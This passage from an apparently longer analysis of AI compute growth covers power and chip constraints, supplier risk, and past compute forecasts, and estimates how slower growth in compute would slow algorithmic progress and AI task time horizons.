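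The next table starts from 1.9 GW for OpenAI at the end of 2025 and 20 GW for the world. At OpenAI's efficiency, the world's 16 million running H100e would need about 17 GW, and rounding up to 20 GW allows for older chips. If world compute grows 2.5× a year, power must grow 1.87× a year.

| End of year | OpenAI, compute at 4× | World, compute at 2.5× | World, compute at 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
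| 2026 | 5.7 GW | 37 GW | 60 GW |
| 2027 | 17 GW | 70 GW | 180 GW |
| 2028 | 51 GW | 130 GW | 540 GW |
| 2029 | 154 GW | 242 GW | 1,620 GW |
| 2030 | 462 GW | 452 GW | 4,860 GW |

The United States has roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity and uses a little under 500 GW on average. By 2030, OpenAI's computing equipment alone would need about as much power as the whole country uses now, before counting cooling and other overhead. If the world's compute quadrupled every year, AI would need more electricity in 2030 than the whole world uses now, which is about 3,500 GW on average.

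OpenAI plans for much slower growth than this. Its target of 30 GW by 2030 means its power would grow 1.7× a year from 2025, and its compute about 2.3× a year if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. Even the middle column's growth of 2.5× a year would require over 200 GW of additional power in 2030 alone.

### What is being built

Over the next year or two, chips look more likely than power to limit growth. CNAS finds that power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips replaced it in 2026. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had shifted to chips.

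SK hynix's chief financial officer expects the power capacity that large cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027. If all of it came online, a doubling would support about 2.7× as much compute (2 × 1.34). That would be enough to sustain the world's recent growth but well short of 4×. His company supplies these cloud companies, and some of the power they have secured could arrive late.

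The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This is weak evidence of how fast total capacity is growing, because the largest project can get equipment and power ahead of others.

A developer that wants a gigawatt from the grid may have to wait for studies, new transmission lines and sometimes a new power plant. The wait is longer if the state pauses approvals for large users. Generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, avoids much of this delay. xAI did so for Colossus, which it completed in 122 days. But only a few companies make large gas turbines, so if many developers do this, they will be short of turbines instead of grid connections.

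Power and chips also affect each other. A company that expects too little power orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand. Chips can then run short even if the power arrives.

### Why longer lead times slow growth

Larger expansions take longer to complete, even for a buyer with enough money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

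| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre | 1–3 years |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

A developer with few chips can grow by renting or buying existing ones. Once its orders are large enough to require new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories, further growth takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

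Longer lead times reduce growth if investors want to see the results of one round before they pay for the next. Suppose each round quadruples a developer's compute. The annual multiple is then

annual multiple = 4^(1 ÷ years per round)

If compute quadruples each round, it grows 4× a year with one-year rounds, 2.5× with 18-month rounds and 2× with two-year rounds. A six-month delay per round would bring a leading developer's growth down to the world's recent rate. Epoch AI extrapolates that OpenAI's stock of compute, worth about $15 billion in 2025, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2× a year, but not until around 2035 once longer lead times are included.

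The argument is weaker if companies order the next round before they know how the last one turned out. They already do this to some extent. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and memory buyers sign contracts for up to five years. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large part of the cloud companies' current capex goes toward later growth rather than compute that goes online the same year. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 also shows no slowdown yet. Overlapping rounds make faster growth possible but leave investors with larger losses if demand disappoints.

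### What suppliers risk

Chip and memory makers face that danger, and their factories take years to build. A supplier that expands 2.5× for customers who end up buying only 1.5× as much will use 60% of its capacity. If it builds too little, it sells everything at high prices, so a shortage is much less dangerous for the supplier than a glut.

According to CNAS, repeated cycles of boom and bust reduced the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. During the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to secure supply, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with excess capacity. TSMC and the major memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although AI spending was already surging. This lower investment partly caused the present shortage.

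Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027, partly because expensive components were weakening demand for consumer products. Chip makers would also be at risk if AI developers deliberately slowed down. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the analyst Zavier Wong argues that chip makers would quickly be affected if their biggest buyers began to pace their spending.

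Suppliers have found ways to share the risk. SK hynix's long-term contracts include deposits and agreed price ranges, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and the machines in them. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that SK hynix also plans to put up factory buildings early, open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand grows. With the buildings already up, the company can respond to new demand without waiting for construction.

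### Will high prices bring more supply?

High prices give suppliers a strong reason to expand, and the record since 2024 gives some reason to think supply can keep up. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage within about a year, and world chip sales kept growing about 2.5× a year while the main constraint moved from packaging to power to memory. TSMC is spending a record $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. The company is also considering a site in Texas and negotiating with Elon Musk's Terafab project about using its capacity.

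But relieving the packaging shortage only required more capacity at one stage of production, whereas making more leading-edge chips and memory requires new clean rooms and scarce machines. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, yet SK hynix expects DRAM growth of only about 25% in 2027. The company also warns that more factories don't automatically mean more supply, because advanced memory takes more work to make and shrinking the circuits adds less capacity than it used to. A rise of 1.2× to 1.5× in TSMC's investment is much smaller than the 3.5× growth in wafer use that quadrupling would require, although AI could cover part of the difference by taking wafers from other industries.

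Even Patel's forecasts, which are high compared with current capex, are too low for the compute added each year to grow 4× annually. He forecasts additions of 30, 50 and 70 GW for 2026 to 2028. If compute per watt improves 1.34× a year, the compute added grows 2.2× in 2027 and 1.9× in 2028. For it to grow 4× in each year, compute per watt would have to improve 2.4× in 2027 and 2.9× in 2028.

More supply should arrive in 2028, when TSMC's new 3 nm factories in Tainan and Japan open. Factories that companies decide to build now, in response to 2026 prices, will mostly open between 2028 and 2031.

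## Checking a projection against earlier forecasts

Forecasters have been extrapolating the growth of AI compute since at least 2018, and several of the dates they made forecasts for have passed. The early forecasts were for single training runs, because researchers published enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the compute. Forecasts for whole fleets of chips came later.

### Tenfold growth every year

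The best-known early analysis is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018 as "AI and Compute". It covers well-known models from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that popularised deep learning in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. That is 2^(12 ÷ 3.4), or 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounds to tenfold.

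OpenAI's compute estimates were probably sound. It counted each model's operations where it could, and otherwise multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. A threefold error in the first or last estimate would change the total of 18 doublings by only 1.6.

Extrapolating the trend was riskier. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Parallelism and spending could both grow quickly from a small base. The largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. So OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but it warned that past trends alone couldn't show how long. The growth rate had also changed once already, since OpenAI's longer data series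 showed compute doubling only about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

### Dating the end by cost

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the trend would become unaffordable:

years left = log10(largest affordable cost ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold a year and the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he estimated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP.

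| Who pays | Possible increase in cost | Time left from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A large company | 2,000-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 years |
| The US government | 20,000-fold | 4.9 to 6.0 years |

Specialised hardware that made compute another 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years, raising the limit to about ten years. Carey found that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the company's limit to between 3.5 and 4.2 years, which doesn't affect his conclusion.

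OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years, a prediction Carey called bold. According to *On AI and Compute*, Ben Garfinkel agreed with Carey that the pace was unsustainable but was more pessimistic about AI progress. He argued that if recent advances had required such huge increases in compute, people should reconsider how much additional compute would achieve.

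Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They priced the trend line itself instead of an actual model. At the end of 2021 the line called for a training run that would cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. With constant prices, it would then pass these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
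| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | | June 2026 |

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of training a model on the trend line would still pass US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed every data-centre GPU for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

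Their chip count was much too high, as they suspected. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, partly by assuming that data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue was also their share of its chips. Nvidia and Google together sold only about 1.4 million in the first three quarters of 2023. But when demand grows 11.5× a year, a twentyfold error in supply moves the date by only 1.2 years.

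### How growth actually slowed

The trend broke long before anyone reached these limits. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) That was about twice the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero, but continuing the trend would have required 20,000. GPT-3's training probably cost under $5 million, far below Carey's $20 billion. A spending limit therefore gives the latest date a trend can end, but the trend may end years earlier.

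Lohn and Musser recognised that the slowdown had probably begun, but they underestimated the growth that followed. They expected progress to rely on better algorithms and specialised applications, with more modest increases in compute. Training compute rose from about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or a little over 4× a year. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes training compute as climbing at "a reduced rate" in the early 2020s, which is true but consistent with very fast growth.

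Their estimate for GPT-4, which was still unreleased, was much closer than the trend line. They guessed the model's size and used a scaling law to calculate that training would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 230,000 petaflop/s-days, and $100 million. The estimate was about twice as high for both compute and cost, while the trend line had reached a million petaflop/s-days before GPT-4's training began.

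Another of Carey's calculations shows how overestimating a growth rate makes a forecast date too early. He estimated that simulating a human brain for eighteen years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, with a huge range of uncertainty, and that the trend would reach this level within 3.5 years, by early 2022. Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million, so the largest runs came close to that level only around 2025.

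### The compute forecast of *AI 2027*

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It is useful here because it separates growth in the world's compute from growth in the leading company's share.

For the world, Dean multiplies two rates. He expects the performance of a given area of chip to improve 1.35× a year, in line with its history, and the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65× a year:

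1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25× a year

Dean's 1.65× comes from the two inputs he considered scarcest, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Suppliers were planning to expand both about 1.6× a year, but Dean expected them to double output instead. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

In his summary, Dean projects that the leading company's share of world compute will grow 1.5× a year. With world compute growing 2.25× a year, the company's compute would grow 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4× a year. Elsewhere, he puts the growth in share at 1.4× a year, which would give 3.15×. Over three years, the company's compute would multiply by 39 at 3.4× a year and by 31 at 3.15×. In his more detailed projection, growth in the share slows over time, with the share rising from 9% in late 2025 to 14% a year later and 18% in late 2027.

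Dean assumes that OpenAI leads. The table compares his figures with Epoch AI's later estimates:

| | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2024 (million H100e) | 8.5 | 6.9 sold |
| World, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 18 | about 20 sold, 16 running |
| World's growth in 2025 | 2.1× | about 3× |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 (H100e) | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (H100e) | 1.6 million | 1.74 million |
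| OpenAI's growth in 2025 | 3.5× | 4.5× |
| OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of chips running |

Dean's end-2025 levels are very close to Epoch AI's estimates, partly by luck. By those estimates, his starting values were too high and his growth rates too low, and the two errors largely cancelled. Estimating OpenAI's compute from its cloud bill gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and growth of 3.2×, which makes his forecast look more accurate.

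Differences in definition explain some of the gap in the world's starting level. Dean includes about 2 million H100e from before 2023, excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, and assumes that chips last roughly four years. Epoch AI counts sales from 2022 onward and never subtracts old chips. Dean also doesn't specify a deployment lag, so 18 million is slightly too low as a count of chips sold and slightly too high as a count of chips running.

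Early estimates of the starting level were also very uncertain. Dean cites Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030. It estimated that at the start of 2024, Microsoft and Meta each had 150,000 to 600,000 H100e, and Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million. Adding these ranges gives a total of 1.1 million to 4 million for the four companies.

Dean was more clearly wrong about growth. He forecast 11 million H100e of new capacity in 2025, and the world added about 14 million. He forecast a total of 40 million for the end of 2026, but sales at recent rates would bring it to between 53 and 57 million. He also underestimated spending. He forecast $600 billion for all AI data centres in 2026, and the hyperscalers alone are on course to spend more than that.

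Dean was right that memory would be scarce but thought it "very unlikely" that wafers would limit AI chips within three years. By 2026, TSMC's chief executive was calling wafers the bottleneck. Faster growth may have made that shortage come sooner.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a review by the scenario's authors, found that compute had mostly grown as predicted, except possibly for the largest training run. Dean had projected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, eight times the compute used for Grok 4. The reviewers' best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stressed that secrecy makes this very uncertain.

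### A forecast from 2026

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on this work and expects growth to slow every year. It starts from about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the beginning of 2026 and reaches about 370 GW in 2031, with the annual multiple falling from 2.2× to 1.25×. If the multiple falls by the same proportion each year, the arithmetic works out:

2.2 × 1.91 × 1.66 × 1.44 × 1.25 ≈ 12.5, and 30 GW × 12.5 ≈ 376 GW

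Constant growth of 2.2× would instead give about 1,550 GW.

The expected slowdown comes mainly from the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 machines will exist by 2031. If they were used only for AI, they could produce enough chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards, and half their capacity would be enough for 390 to 430 GW. The forecast stays within the half-capacity limit, while constant growth would exceed even the full-capacity limit.

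This check is more informative than a spending limit because the number of machines can't change as quickly as a budget. But the 50% share is an assumption, and the limit changes in proportion to it. No one can grade the forecast yet. Its starting level is hard to compare with others, since Dean gives 15 GW for 2025, and the world's running chips would need about 17 GW at OpenAI's efficiency. Europe 2031 may be counting cooling and other overhead, or chips that aren't yet running.

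### Recurring errors and how to detect them

A projection can be too high if it is fitted to a surge. The 2012 to 2018 trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large training run for its time. Compute grew about 2.8× a year from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compared with just over 4× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Chip sales show the same problem. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reported growth of 3.3× a year over a period that includes the 2023 boom. Growth since 2024 has been about 2.5× a year, below the 90% interval in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which starts at 2.7×. Such an interval covers uncertainty about the past trend, not about whether the trend will continue.

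Refitting the trend without its first year, then without its last point, can reveal this error. If the rate changes a lot, it isn't stable enough to project far ahead. One accurate short-range forecast is weak evidence for a long-range projection. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected hyperscaler capex of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. But two quantities that start equal and grow 1.7× and 2× a year would differ by only 4% after one quarter, and by a factor of almost two after four years.

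A projection of developers' share of the world's compute can go wrong by combining growth rates that measure different things. In early 2025, the available figures included 4× to 5× a year for the largest training runs and 2.3× a year for Epoch AI's estimate of installed Nvidia compute since 2019. The first covers single runs, and the second covers one maker's chips over a different period. Dividing the first by the second, as if they were the growth rates of the developers and the world, would make the top two developers' share almost double each year and go from 18% to 100% in about two and a half years. If their share instead rose by a third a year, as in Epoch AI's illustration for the top two, it would take six years.

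Units can cause the same problem. Europe 2031 describes a slowdown from 3.4× historically to 2.2× today, in a forecast measured in gigawatts. If the 3.4× refers to H100e, the equivalent power growth would be only about 2.5×, and most of the slowdown would disappear. Comparing two multiples requires knowing each one's unit and period, whose compute it covers, and whether it measures a total or yearly additions.

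Dean's projection of the largest training runs assumed that the leading company would devote a constant share of its compute, about 40%, to training until 2027. For 2024, he put research experiments at only 4%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. Dean's categories differ somewhat, since he counts the generation of training data separately, but the gap is very large. This may explain why he was nearly right about the fleet but probably wrong about the largest run. Writing a projection as a product of factors makes it easier to find the ones held constant, and varying them shows how much the result depends on them.

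**Treating a budget as fixed.** Carey's $20 billion limit was reasonable in 2018, but OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. How much such an error matters depends on how fast costs are growing. If the true limit is ten times higher, the end moves back by

ln 10 ÷ ln(annual growth in cost)

Raising the assumed spending limit tenfold delays the date a trend reaches it by one year at tenfold annual growth, two years at 3.1×, and more than four at 1.7×, the recent trend in hyperscaler capex. Spending limits were therefore a good way to date the end of the 2018 trend, but they are much less reliable for today's. Recalculating with a limit ten times higher is a quick way to check whether a predicted date depends on the budget.

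Forecasts can go wrong by treating plans as outcomes. Brockman's five-year expectation failed within two years. Dean projected that xAI would gain 1.3 million H100e in 2025, based on an announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers that year. Epoch AI estimates that it gained about 0.4 million. Projections based on plans can also be too low. Dean's figures, which used Google's announced spending for 2025, imply that Google would own about 4 million H100e at the end of the year, while Epoch AI estimates roughly 5 million.

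Europe 2031 assumes that most announced European data centres will open, raising the continent's capacity from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. It acknowledges that some may never be built and that others haven't been announced yet. A reader can check how much of a company's planned capacity is already under construction, and how much of its last plan opened on time.

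## Working out what slower compute growth would mean for AI progress

If OpenAI and Anthropic stop gaining share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total, lately about 2.5× a year rather than 4×. If funding or factory capacity also fails to keep up, growth could drop to 1.5× a year or less. AI progress would probably slow in either case, but the size of the slowdown would depend on factors that compute figures don't measure, such as how developers divide their chips among different uses and how quickly their algorithms improve.

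### Flat sales still add chips

Suppose the capacity added each year has grown 2.5× annually for some time and then stays flat. By then, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the installed base. If that base is 1, chipmakers keep adding 0.6 a year, so it reaches 1.6 after one year and 2.2 after two. The base therefore grows 1.6× in the first year and about 1.4× in the second.

Flat spending is milder than flat sales of computing power, because chips keep getting cheaper. If price-performance improves 1.3× a year, a constant budget buys 1.3× as much new capacity each year:

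| Years after growth stops | Base, flat new capacity | Growth | Base, flat spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6× | 1.8 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.4× | 2.8 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.3× | 4.1 | 1.5× |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.2× | 8.1 | 1.4× |

Retiring old chips would lower both paths. If chips last four years and the same capacity is added each year, installed compute stops growing at about 2.5 times its starting size. If spending is flat instead, installed compute keeps growing, which is one reason Epoch AI sees no cause to expect a "wall" in 2029. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes the same difference in general terms, stating that a constant yearly budget adds compute linearly unless efficiency keeps doubling.

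### From compute to error, and from error to ability

Scaling laws relate equal factors of compute to equal proportional cuts in error, so a natural measure of pace is the time a tenfold increase takes:

years per tenfold increase = ln 10 ÷ ln(annual multiple)

The last column below uses the same illustrative exponent as before, *b* = 0.1, and sets the removable part of today's error to 1.00.

| Annual multiple | Years per tenfold increase | Compute after five years | Removable error after five years |
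|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.7 | 1,024× | 0.50 |
| 2.5× | 2.5 | 98× | 0.63 |
| 1.5× | 5.7 | 7.6× | 0.82 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining removable error by about 21%. The error falls from 1.00 to 0.79, then to 0.63, then to 0.50, so the absolute reductions are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13. Slower compute growth therefore delays reductions that were already getting smaller.

A modest cut in errors can make a model much more useful, so useful ability need not improve by smaller and smaller amounts. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that fails on 1% of steps completes the task 37% of the time, and one that fails on 0.5% completes it 61% of the time. Reaching 98% requires a failure rate of 0.02% per step, so the last gains in reliability may need a far larger cut in errors.

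This affects how to interpret the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI agents' ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026), the research organisation that measures these horizons, warns that a task being shorter than a model's 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate it to the model. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

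### How long the largest run can outgrow the fleet

A developer whose compute fleet grows more slowly can still enlarge its biggest training run by giving it a larger share of the fleet, and there is plenty of room to do so. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $2 billion on compute for serving users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of the R&D compute spending, or roughly 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

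Denain and Wu then used stock-market filings to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. All three estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, which would leave less room for growth than the estimates suggest.

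Suppose a developer raises final runs from 7% to 35% of its compute, a fivefold increase. If its fleet grows 2.5× a year, its final runs can keep growing 4× a year for

ln 5 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.5) = 3.4 years

and 5× a year for 2.3 years. Epoch AI gave a shorter estimate in 2025, when it thought that training runs could grow 5× a year for another one to two years even if fleets slowed.

Using this buffer would leave less compute for experiments. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users. If a developer with that split used 35% of its compute for final runs, it would have only 15% left for experiments. Demand from users is also growing faster than the capacity to serve them, which makes it harder to move chips to training. OpenAI has at times enlarged the buffer instead. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, its largest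 run shrank in 2025 while its research compute spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

Longer runs provide a smaller buffer, and this one has an unusually clear limit. A developer that starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length it would do better to wait. If algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, a run of length *T* that must finish by a fixed date achieves the most when

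*T* = 12 months ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 8.6 months

This reproduces Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch finds that runs have been lengthening 1.4× a year and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth would slow noticeably when runs stopped lengthening, unless developers put more chips on each run. The limit would be higher if algorithms improved more slowly. At 2× a year, developers would have less reason to wait for better algorithms, and the best run length would rise to about a year.

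### How fast algorithms improve

Developers also get more from the same compute through better algorithms and data. Researchers usually express this as *effective compute*, the amount of compute that would have given the same result with the older methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Estimates of how fast the efficiency gain grows differ enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.
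- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly 2× to 6×.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest figure.

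Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. The 60× is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Developers catching up to that level can train on a stronger model's outputs, an option the first developer to reach it didn't have. The 1.6× excludes better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains. Much of the rest of the spread comes from weak evidence. Few developers publish their training compute, benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, and almost nobody outside the companies can measure gains from post-training, the stage that teaches models to reason and follow instructions.

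Researchers disagree just as much about how important algorithms have been relative to compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, for a total of about 11×. On a logarithmic scale, compute (hardware and investment together) accounts for 55% of that growth. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes far more to compute. It finds that compute at the frontier grew 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by developers brought a 7.5-fold gain. If those were the only two factors, compute's share would be 81%. The study also finds that efficiency differs by up to 61-fold between individual developers, so private methods matter too, though mostly for making small models more efficient. It concludes that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if it has to rely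 on better methods.

### Whether algorithms need growing compute

Slower compute growth would slow AI progress more if algorithmic progress depends on it, because algorithms would then improve more slowly too. If algorithms keep improving at their own pace, they partly offset the slowdown in compute. The table shows both cases, starting from annual growth of 4× in compute and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. In the dependent case, the logarithm of the annual efficiency multiple falls in proportion to the logarithm of the annual compute multiple.

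| Compute growth | Effective compute, algorithms independent | Years per tenfold | Effective compute, algorithms dependent | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12× | 0.9 | 12× | 0.9 |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 1.1 | 5.2× | 1.4 |
| 1.5× | 4.5× | 1.5 | 2.1× | 3.2 |

At 2.5× the two cases are not far apart. At 1.5× the dependence doubles the time that each tenfold gain takes.

Algorithmic progress may depend on compute because researchers need compute to test ideas. Many improvements that work in small models fail in large ones, so a developer with little compute for experiments can't tell which to keep. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute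 alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

But his count treats all innovations alike, and a few may matter far more than the rest. He also finds that the compute used for the more demanding innovations doubles every year. A developer whose experimental compute grows 2.5× a year could keep up, but at 1.5× its compute would shrink by a quarter each year relative to what those innovations require.

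Compute growth and algorithmic progress may also be linked because some algorithms help only at scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with individual improvements removed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90%. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, so its advantage grew with compute.

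Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 along the compute trend for notable models, which lies well below the largest training runs of that year. They could account for a total gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers supplied 352× and a better balance between data and model size another 3.7×:

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 = 88%

On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was two old discoveries becoming more beneficial as compute increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller without more compute.

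The evidence is suggestive but limited. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude of compute. Models also improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explain this more easily than scale does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If growth stopped, they would have reason to look for other kinds. Nobody has observed a long period of flat compute at a leading developer, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

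### A forecast of task lengths

The most direct study of a slowdown is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Under these assumptions, the two rates must be proportional:

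future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

with all growth measured in logarithms. Horizons had been doubling every seven months. If that pace went with compute growth of 4× a year, it would slow to a doubling every 10.6 months at 2.5× and every two years at 1.5×.

The proportionality holds only if each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. After they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training data, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families. On that slope, ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to shrink slightly at the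 top of the compute range.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more doublings remain when growth slows, and each one takes more time. Slowing from seven months to 10.6 months per doubling delays a milestone by a year and a half if it is five doublings away when the slowdown begins, and by three years if it is ten doublings away.

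Whitfill and colleagues varied two of their assumptions. When they assumed that human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they assumed that the gains from compute shrink at larger scales, for which the data offer weak evidence, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to whether these gains shrink than to whether researchers contribute.

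The model's dates rest on data and spending plans from 2025. If horizons grow faster than the old trend before compute slows, fewer doublings remain and the delays shrink. The model's main assumption, that compute is the only bottleneck in research, is also contestable because it excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research by themselves.

### The case for a visible slowdown

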